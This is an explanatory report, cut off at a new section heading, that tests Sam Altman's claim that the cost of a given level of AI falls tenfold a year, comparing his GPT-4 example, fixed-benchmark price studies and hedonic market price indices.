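# Sam Altman's claim that the cost of AI falls tenfold every year

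## What Altman claimed and what his own example shows

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, charge software developers by the amount of text the models read and write. Those charges have fallen steeply since 2023. The best-known estimate of the decline comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In February 2025 he published *Three Observations*, a short blog essay on the economics of AI. Its second observation is that the cost of using "a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months", and that "lower prices lead to much more use". As evidence, Altman wrote that the price per token fell about 150x between OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gave as "2x every 18 months".

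Altman's other two observations explain why the rate matters to him. He argues that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain costs a multiple of the one before. Rapidly falling prices make each gain affordable soon after someone has first paid for it. He also believes the value of steady gains in intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop.

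Altman's claim about use is separate from his claim about price, and his essay gives no figures for it. Prices could fall tenfold a year while use barely changed.

### Tokens, prices and "a given level"

Language models process text in tokens, each about a short word or part of a longer one. Providers post list prices, usually in dollars per million tokens, before any discounts. The rate for output (the text the model writes) is higher than the rate for input (the text a customer sends). Analysts often average the two into a blended price, using weights they choose. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, use a ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

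The customer buys inference, which means running a finished model to produce an answer. Training is the much larger computation that creates the model. Altman explained the difference to infrastructure investors in March 2026 (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to the second an adult then needs to answer a physics question.

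The price per token doesn't by itself give the cost of "a given level of AI". Somebody has to decide which models count as the same level, which in practice means choosing a test. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, since it is the price per token multiplied by that number. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued similarly in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that customers do not want tokens for their own sake, and that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and human oversight.

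GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and needs fewer of them for many languages other than English, so comparing prices per token somewhat understates the saving in those languages. The list price is what the buyer pays, and it can fall because of competition as well as because the provider's costs have fallen.

### Checking the 150x

The list prices behind Altman's example are public, so anyone can redo the calculation. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026) confirms that GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, and Epoch AI's blended figure implies $30 per million input tokens. *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates for GPT-4o and for GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper model that OpenAI released two months later. The last column of the table converts each price drop into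 an annual factor, the number of times cheaper something becomes in a year.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Blended price | Fall from GPT-4 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7.50 | 5x | about 4x |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 | about 143x | about 41x |
| GPT-4o, August version | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4.38 | about 8.6x | about 4.6x |

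Altman's 150x figure fits the price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, not to GPT-4o, the model he named. Even the cheaper August version of GPT-4o cost one twelfth as much as GPT-4 for input and one sixth as much for output, so any blend of the two gives a drop of between 6x and 12x. For GPT-4o mini, the range is 100x to 200x. A blend of 80% input and 20% output puts GPT-4 at $36 and GPT-4o mini at $0.24, a drop of exactly 150x.

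The AI researcher Andrew Ng had used that 80/20 blend about five months before Altman's essay to compare the same two models Altman would name. In *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (2024), Ng calculated that the price fell from $36 for GPT-4 to $4 for GPT-4o in 17 months, a 9x drop, or about 79% a year. OpenAI also offered a half-price service for customers willing to wait up to 24 hours for their answers, which brought the drop to 18x.

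A talk from September 2024 suggests where Altman's number came from. Dane Vahey of OpenAI said at Bentley University that the price of a million tokens had dropped from $36 to $0.25 in 18 months, a 144-fold drop. *OpenAI's cost dropped from $36 to $0.25 in 18 months* (Demirkaya, 2024), which reports the talk, does not name the models, but $36 is GPT-4's price on the 80/20 blend and $0.25 is within a cent of GPT-4o mini's. So OpenAI staff were probably already comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini, and "GPT-4o" in Altman's post may be a slip for "GPT-4o mini" or a loose name for the whole family. The post carries no correction, and press coverage such as Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months* repeated the sentence as he wrote it.

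Altman's claim is about the cost of a given level of AI, so the corrected example is fair if GPT-4o mini is as good as GPT-4. Most of the evidence suggests it is at least as good. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini scored 48% on the hardest tier of MATH, a competition mathematics test. The full GPT-4o scored the same, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 23%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, GPT-4o mini has a rating of 1,273 and GPT-4 has 1,186. But GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, while OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), reports 82% for the small model. By July 2024, a customer who needed GPT-4's mathematical ability could have had it for 143x less. If they needed its range of knowledge and were choosing only among these OpenAI models, they would have had to pay for GPT-4o,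 and the price fall would have been 5x to 9x.

Neither version of Altman's example gives a tenfold annual fall. A fall of 150x over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024 is about 43x a year, while the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is between 4x and 4.6x a year. If the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen tenfold a year, it would have been about $1.70 in July 2024. GPT-4o mini sold for less than a sixth of that at the time, and GPT-4o for more than four times as much. Tenfold lies between the two rates, so it is plausible as a long-run average. But a single pair of models can't establish an average, and here the choice of the second model changes the annual rate by a factor of about ten.

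### The comparison with Moore's law

Altman gives the pace of Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which is about 1.6x a year. At that pace, a tenfold change takes about five years. He claims that AI prices fall tenfold in one year, which means they halve every 3.6 months.

Altman compares the price of AI with Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip, not a price. The usual doubling time is two years, or about 1.4x a year, which would have made his contrast look stronger. His 18-month figure is a common variant that DevX also used when reporting on the essay. The comparison has some basis, because denser chips did make computing much cheaper. Altman had also used the name for falling prices before. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour toward zero.

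Comparing prices with prices gives a similar result. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 13x a year, about six times as fast as the price of computing power.

### How Altman has restated the rate

Altman has repeated the claim several times since, though the number has varied considerably. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" and that it had cut the cost of each unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reported both remarks. Five years at that rate would be a fall of more than 100,000x. A fall that large would take the price of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model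 of 2020, from $60 per million tokens in late 2021 to well below a tenth of a cent. In Epoch AI's table, the cheapest model at GPT-3's level cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024. That is a fall of some 860x in just under three years, or about tenfold a year, but over a shorter period than Altman described.

In November 2025, according to Aigazine, Altman wrote that he had "consistently underestimated" how fast the price of intelligence falls, and called a 300x improvement in one year "nuts". The figure comes from ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning puzzles. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% at an estimated $200 a task, and GPT-5.1 now scored slightly lower, 72.8%, at $0.67. These costs per task depend on both the price of a token and the number of tokens used. The $200 estimate is also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a thread on X (Ord (2025))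 that the benchmark's organisers had raised it from $20. On their original estimate, the fall would have been 30x.

The figures from 2026 vary just as widely. At a town hall in January, Altman suggested that systems at the level of GPT-5.2 could be roughly 100 times cheaper to run by the end of 2027, IT Brief UK reported. That forecast amounts to 10x or 11x a year. In early March, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model had dropped 100-fold in 18 months, according to Broadband Breakfast. That is about 22x a year. A week later, at the BlackRock summit on 11 March (the date is from Lichtenberg (2026), *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*), Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000x cheaper between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. He put the interval at 16 months, then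 said it might have been a little longer. The drop works out to almost 180x a year over 16 months, or 100x a year over 18 months, counting from the preview of o1 in September 2024. He named no problem and gave no prices, so nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure as they can the one in the essay.

The very large numbers all concern reasoning models on hard tasks, measured from a first version that was extremely expensive to run. Altman explained at the summit that the field is early in this way of building models and still does many things "in dumb ways". If he is right, prices should fall unusually fast in the first year or so after a new ability appears, and 300x or 1,000x should not be read as a new general rate. When Altman speaks generally, he still tends to give a tenfold figure. On a podcast from The Times, which The AI Corner quotes, he said that the price of a given level of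 intelligence falls about 10x a year "once it's achieved". That condition is missing from the essay and narrows the claim considerably. The fall starts only after some model has reached the level, at whatever price, so the newest and most capable model can cost as much as its predecessor did, or more, without contradicting him.

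## The falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score

The most direct test of Altman's claim is to fix a level of AI performance and track its price. Researchers choose a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it. For each date, they find the cheapest model on sale that scores at least that well, and its price is the fixed-performance price. A new model changes this price only if it reaches the chosen score and is cheaper than every earlier model that does, so a better but more expensive model has no effect.

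The researchers then plot the logarithm of the price against time and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the price falls by the same factor every year, and the slope gives the factor. If the natural logarithm of the price drops by *b* a year, the price falls by a factor of e^*b*, so for a tenfold annual fall *b* is about 2.3.

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a broad academic exam. In Epoch AI's data, five models in turn became the cheapest to score at least that high. The table below gives their blended prices per million tokens, and the last column gives the price on Epoch AI's fitted line.

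| Date | Cheapest model scoring 86% or more | Price | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $66.21 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | $2.63 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | $2.44 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | $0.35 |

The price fell about 208x in 23 months, or 16x a year, and the fitted line falls at almost the same rate. But the actual price fell in jumps. After Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, no cheaper model reached the score for more than eight months, and then Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cut the price 12x. Comparing the first and latest prices the day before that release would have given a rate of 4.5x a year. For a single score over a year or two, the rate depends heavily on when the series ends.

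### Early estimates, from 9x to 900x

Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put the decline at tenfold a year before Altman did, in *Welcome to LLMflation*, a blog post from November 2024. A month after Altman's essay, Cottier, Snodin, Owen and Adamczewski (2025) applied the fixed-score method to six benchmarks for Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, and found that prices fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell 40x a year.

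The 900x figure is less impressive than it looks. Judging by the fitted prices, it is the annual rate of decline in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, based on four models released within seven months. An annual rate assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI similarly warned that the fastest declines had all happened in the latest year, so it was less clear that they would last.

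The rate also depends heavily on the test. By the same fitted prices, GPT-4's level became 16x cheaper a year on MMLU, about 36x on HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), 40x on GPQA Diamond and nearly 80x on Chatbot Arena. Each rate starts from GPT-4 at the same price, so the differences come from the cheaper models that later matched its scores. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12, beat GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond by 53% to 33%, but it isn't among the models that matched GPT-4 on MMLU. Small models tend to be weaker on general knowledge than on reasoning, which may be why the price fell most slowly on MMLU.

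Costs have also fallen fast on other coding tests. The cost of reaching a fixed score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has halved about every two months, a drop of roughly 64-fold a year.

### Counting the cost of a whole test

Epoch AI's 2025 figures are prices per token, so they don't account for changes in how many tokens a model uses. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) measured how misleading this can be by running eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

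At MIT, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the problem by pricing the whole test. They collected token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and lists what they cost, for April 2024 to November 2025. They always took the cheapest provider. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on a benchmark, and multiplying the two gave the cost of running that benchmark once. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

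log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100% to match the S-shaped rise of scores with computing power. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. This method uses models at every score at once, whereas the earlier method needs a separate series for each chosen score.

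In their main version, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, because a buyer who cares about cost would normally ignore it. The remaining models are labelled "best-value" in the table. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of an American school mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults.

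| Benchmark | Best-value models, fall per year | 90% confidence interval | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x | 4.6x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x | 4.7x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 1.6x | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues sum up their main results as price declines of 5x to 10x a year, but the intervals are wide. All three include both sixfold and tenfold declines. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points in the main version, also includes no decline at all.

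These rates are well below most of Epoch AI's from 2025, partly because Gundlach and colleagues count the extra tokens that reasoning models use and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They also suggest that their data start too late to catch an unusually fast early phase, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's remark that its fastest declines were the most recent. Gundlach and colleagues' results are closer to those of Erol and colleagues (2025), who found that the expected cost of getting one correct answer, or "cost-of-pass", fell 24.5x a year on MATH-500 and 3.2x on AIME 2024, both mathematics tests.

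The rates behind these averages also vary widely. When the MIT group sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. In the band from 40% to 60%, the cost dropped so suddenly that a straight line fits badly, and the group suspects a burst of competition caused the drop.

### What made the same score cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better technology from that of thinner profit margins by looking at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any company can host them. Hosts of the same model compete on price, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the computing. For the best-value open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x a year on OTIS Mock AIME.

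Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.4x of that. Dividing it out leaves a little over 3x a year, which the group attributes to algorithmic progress. This covers better training data, designs that use only part of the network for each token, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The remaining cause is competition, measured roughly by the gap between open-weight models and the market as a whole, which is about 1.2x a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5x on OTIS Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond, multiplying the three factors (1.4 × 3.2 × 1.2) gives roughly the overall 5.3x.

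The 3x is what remains after the other factors are removed, so any error in them affects it too. *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, the hardware study that the group relies on, implies a factor of 1.3 rather than 1.4, which would raise the algorithmic share to about 3.5x. The group also cites a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency, with hardware held constant, as a similar result, but that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8x a year. The restriction to best-value models matters even more. Across all open-weight models, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced.

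### Thirteenfold a year, and slower with age

The newest large estimate is also the closest to Altman's figure. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Like the MIT group, they measured the cost of answering the questions, so a model with a low token price doesn't look cheaper than it is if it uses more tokens. They found that the cost had fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to the 13x a year reported in Roodman and Bye's summary.

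According to Roodman and Bye, coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. The rate varied by subject, at 7x to 10x a year on game puzzles such as chess and 16x to 19x on mathematics. Some of the declines were uneven. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

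The most important result for Altman's claim is that the cost of reaching a given level falls more slowly as time passes. When a model first reaches the level, the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium for a short time, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the slowdown is steady, the rate drops to tenfold a year after about a year and a half. Buyers can therefore expect the cost of something models first did last month to fall much more than tenfold over the next year, and the cost of something an old model could already do to fall less.

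How long ago models first reached each score probably also explains much of the spread between score bands in the MIT study. When its data ended, models had only recently reached the highest GPQA Diamond scores but had reached the lowest ones years earlier.

Roodman and Bye give an example from the fast early phase. They estimate that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This works out to a fall of more than 80x a year, about six times the study's average factor.

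It is unclear which model the example starts from. Roodman and Bye call it o3 and give its release date as 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April. If the 30 cents is o3-mini's cost, the interval is right and only the model's name is imprecise. If it is the full o3's cost, the interval shrinks to about 15 months and the annual rate roughly doubles.

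### What "times faster" means

Roodman and Bye also calculate that AI has become cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. These multiples are ratios between the slopes of the fitted lines, not between the factors by which prices fell each year.

TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100x between 1991 and 2024, or only 1.15x a year. Dividing AI's yearly factor of 13 by 1.15 gives about 11, but dividing their natural logarithms, 2.56 and 0.14, gives about 18. This means batteries took about 18 years to become 13x cheaper, which AI did in one year. For computing power, "six times faster" implies that the price fell about 1.5x a year, halving every 19 or 20 months. That is close to the 18-month doubling Altman used for Moore's law.

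This comparison covers different periods. The AI data start in 2023, with earlier figures partly extrapolated, while the computing series ends in 2001 and the records for the other technologies cover decades. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, so a few early years may give a higher rate than a longer record would. Also, a kilowatt-hour of battery storage was the same thing in 1991 as in 2024, but two models with the same test score may not be equally useful.

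### Whether equal scores mean equal models

A model can score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This exaggerates the price decline only if it helps the newer, cheaper models more than the older model that set the level. That is quite likely. GPQA came out in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, so Phi 4 could have trained on its questions but the original GPT-4 could not. The effect may be substantial. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that dropping benchmarks with signs of such contamination from a market-wide price index changed the index's annual factor by about 1.6x, though it barely changed the ranking of models.

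Developers can also tune a cheap model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak, and the price of GPT-4-level performance there still fell by a factor of nearly 80 a year, which is some evidence that neither problem explains most of the decline. It isn't a perfect check, because companies can tune models to please voters. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. They believe their numbers are reasonably representative but caution against treating them as exact.

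Nils Lehr, a reader of their summary, raised the different objection that part of the fall in price may be a subsidy, because investors cover large losses at AI companies. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has less reason to sell below cost for long. The declines of 4.6x and 4.7x a year for the best-value open-weight models are therefore probably a better guide to the fall in the underlying cost than the rates for the whole market, at least for the period to November 2025.

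The method also assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest model that reaches the score, and many don't. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, the price declines shrank to between 1.6x and 7x a year. They argue that developers of those models were often aiming at something else, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test, so the slower rates need not mean slower progress. That is a fair defence of the method as a measure of technology, but it is less helpful to customers who need the speed.

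*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog electronic circuits, illustrates how much switching to cheaper models matters. The cost of reaching a given overall score has fallen sharply. But on questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, and that saving came from cheaper models becoming able to answer them correctly. For any one question, the cost of a fully correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

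## Price indices for the whole market and why they fall more slowly

A fixed-performance price is what a buyer pays if they always switch to the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Economists who measure inflation usually want to know how prices have changed across everything on sale. Studies that apply their methods to AI mostly find that prices fall by a factor of about two a year, far less than the factor of ten Altman claims.

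### Two ways to build an index

Suppose a company launches Model A in January 2024 at $10 per million tokens. In January 2025 it launches Model B, which is twice as capable, at the same price. In January 2026 it launches Model C, which is twice as capable again, also at $10. The company cuts each model's price by 5% during its first year and withdraws it soon after the next one arrives.

A matched-model index follows the price of each existing product and averages the changes. Model A gets 5% cheaper in 2024 and Model B gets 5% cheaper in 2025, so the index goes from 100 to about 90. The launches have no effect on the index. Model B has no price from before January 2025 to compare with, and its later prices are compared with its first price, which already includes the extra ability. The index has therefore fallen by only about a tenth, even though $10 buys four times as much ability as it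 did two years earlier.

A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how much more the market charges for a better product, and then how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same. If twice the ability normally costs twice as much, launching Model B at Model A's original price counts as halving the price, and the index falls from 100 to 25 between the first launch and the third. If twice the ability normally costs only 40% more, each launch counts as dividing the price by 1.4, and the index ends at 51 for the same models.

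Economists often give these rates in natural logs, where a tenfold annual fall is 2.30. A log rate of 0.07 means prices fall by a factor of about 1.07 a year, and 0.51 means a factor of about 1.7.

The choice of index matters for official statistics. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, with no hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index. Matched-model figures have already understated the fall in microprocessor prices, because the list prices of existing chips stopped moving much and the improvement came through new chips.

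### A hedonic index of AI prices

Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute built both kinds of index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, most of them recovered from archived web pages. No single benchmark covers all the models, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability scale. The method comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each score depends on the model's capability θ, the benchmark's difficulty *d* and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, *a*:

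logit(score) = *a* × (θ − *d*) + error

A second regression then relates prices to capability:

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ(month) + error

Here β is the premium for capability, and the monthly change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. Zhu refits the regression in overlapping 13-month windows because the premium changes over time. The main results use only 496 models because many others have a price but no usable benchmark scores.

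From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The main hedonic index fell 0.51, or about 40% (1.7x) a year. Its 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.89, so even the fast end is only 2.4x a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but the models also became more capable. At the prevailing price premium for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

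The index fell in steps as cheap, capable models arrived. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. The Chinese open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and two small versions of GPT-5 entered in September. The prices of models already on sale barely changed in either month.

All of the decline came in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so there is no clear evidence that prices fell in that period. The interval still allows for a modest fall of up to 0.19, equivalent to about 1.4x a year.

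With so few steps, the rate depends on which months the index covers. Leaving out the February drop lowers it to 0.43. An earlier version of Zhu's paper gave 0.73 because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of the archive. Zhu later concluded that the August drop came from the change of source, because the median price change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August.

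### The same ranking but a different rate

Benchmark scores only estimate a model's capability, and the index depends on how the regression handles the error in those estimates. Zhu tried three treatments and does not know which is correct. The main one draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability and combines the results. The draws don't use prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability and makes the decline look smaller. The second treats the best estimate as exact. The third, regression calibration, pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that entered the data in the same month.

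Contamination could also distort the scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones, and six of them gave different results for models of similar capability released in different years, as one would expect if some models had trained on the questions. Zhu recalculated the index without those six. The table gives the log rates, with the annual factors in brackets.

| Treatment of error | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
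|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main) | 0.51 (1.7x) | 0.34 (1.4x) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (2.1x) | 0.35 (1.4x) |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 (2.4x) | 0.38 (1.5x) |

Dropping the six benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998), but it cut the rate in the bottom row by more than half. This can happen because a hedonic index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Without the six benchmarks, the models' average capability gain over the period was about the same (1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48), but the typical price premium for one standard deviation of capability halved. The same progress therefore counted for about half as much in the index, just as Model B's launch counted for less when twice the ability cost only 40% more.

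In the main version, the change from 0.51 to 0.34 is small enough to be due to chance. The exercise also doesn't prove that the six benchmarks leaked, because models from different years differ in other ways. But contamination is unlikely to explain the gap between Zhu's rates and Altman's, since removing the suspect benchmarks widens it.

### The OECD's index and Du's price tiers

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has its own index, which includes models for images and sound. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80% in two years. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025, which makes the fall about 2.4x a year. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, gives a later figure for language models alone, a fall of nearly 80% from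 January 2024 to April 2026, or about 2x a year.

The OECD's method differs from Zhu's in several ways. The methodological note for the OECD's *AIKoD data* defines a model's price as the average across all the cloud providers that offer it, so an expensive provider counts as much as a cheap one. The OECD also adjusts output prices for the hidden tokens that reasoning models use. But the formula in the note would make those models look cheaper instead of more expensive, so it is probably inverted. Despite these differences, the OECD's rates are within or close to Zhu's range.

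*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds even slower price declines, but for a reason that has little to do with the pace of progress. Du, an economist at Wuhan University, sorted 60 price records into tiers, mainly by input-token price, and fitted a curve to each tier.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for price to halve | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2x |
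| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6x |
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9x |

Sorting models by price hides much of the fall in price. If a company cuts a model's price from $6 to $4, or replaces it with an equally good one at $4, the model moves from the flagship tier to the mid tier. The flagship tier loses one of its cheapest models, so its average price may even rise. Strict price limits would also cap the measured decline, because the average price in a tier that runs from $0.50 to $5 can never fall more than tenfold. Du does not apply the limits strictly and starts the mid-tier example with GPT-4 at $30, which probably makes that tier's decline look faster.

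Du estimates that the cost of equal quality fell much faster, by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about 6x a year. The curves for the tiers also fit poorly. In the flagship tier, the curve explains only 3% of the variation in log prices.

### How 13x and 1.7x can both be right

Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score and estimate that its price falls 13x a year. Gundlach and colleagues do the same and estimate 5x to 10x. Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight. Suppose 100 equally capable models cost $10 each, and a new one matches them for $1. The price of the cheapest model at that level falls tenfold that day. In an index with equal weights, the new model is one listing among 101, so the average falls by about 2%.

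Weighting all models equally can be misleading if few people buy the overpriced ones. Zhu could check this for 56 models in 2025, using archived data on how much customers used each one through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. For these models, a simpler hedonic index fell 1.94 a year in logs with equal weights, or 7x. It fell 3.07, or about 21x, when Zhu weighted the models by the tokens customers used, so at least in this group, prices fell faster for the models that customers used more.

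Weighting by use explains only part of the gap between 1.7x and 21x, since the same 56 models gave 7x without weights. The subset also covers only 2025, when all of the main index's decline occurred, and only models with recorded use on one marketplace. The interval on the weighted figure is very wide, from about 5x to 58x. Zhu treats the result as evidence that weighting by use makes the decline steeper, not as an estimate of how much steeper it would be for the whole market.

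Zhu also used the same data to track the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, which is close to the method behind the fast estimates. With the level set at the January 2025 median, the price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year (0.46 in logs). At the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3 (0.84 in logs), though plausible errors in the capability scale put that figure anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3 (0.22 to 1.45 in logs). Tracking the cheapest model is therefore not enough on its own to produce a rate near tenfold, which makes the gap with the fast estimates harder to explain.

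The age of the capability level probably explains some of the remaining difference. Half the models in the January 2025 index were by definition already above the median, so competition had had time to lower the price of median capability. Roodman and Bye's average includes scores that models had only just reached, where the cost falls fastest. Zhu's faster rate of decline for the higher level fits this pattern.

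The choice of benchmarks also matters. Zhu's scale uses older tests of general knowledge and common sense that the 13x figure leaves out. Small, cheap models may lag on those tests.

The studies also cover different periods, which makes a large difference for the OECD's first index. Over the months that index covers, the price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU fell 4.5x a year, compared with 2.4x for the index, a fairly small gap. The 16x rate for MMLU depends on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out just after the index ends. But different dates don't explain every gap, because Roodman and Bye's example of a 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond covers almost exactly the same months as Zhu's index.

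Zhu's main index measures the price of a token, while the 13x figure measures the cost of answering a question. Longer reasoning can raise the cost of a question. But Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit, so if a newer model can reach an old score with much less reasoning, the cost per question falls even when the price per token stays the same.

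Zhu also tried to measure the cost per task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results are too uncertain to establish a decline. The central estimate ranges from a fall of 0.58 a year in logs to a rise of 0.79, depending on the version, and every interval includes zero.

The data are too limited to test the 13x figure, so these results do not contradict it. The token counts come from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026. Zhu applied them to every earlier month, so the results leave out any change in how many tokens a given model uses. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were, at some point between April 2025 and July 2026, the cheapest way to reach a score in Emberson and Roodman's study, so most of the models behind the fast decline are missing. A proper test would need monthly token counts,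 as Zhu recommends, and far more of those models.

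## Total spending, use and the consequences of cheaper AI

Altman's essay also claimed that "lower prices lead to much more use". Total spending is price multiplied by use, so it rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much, total spending halves.

### Records of spending and use

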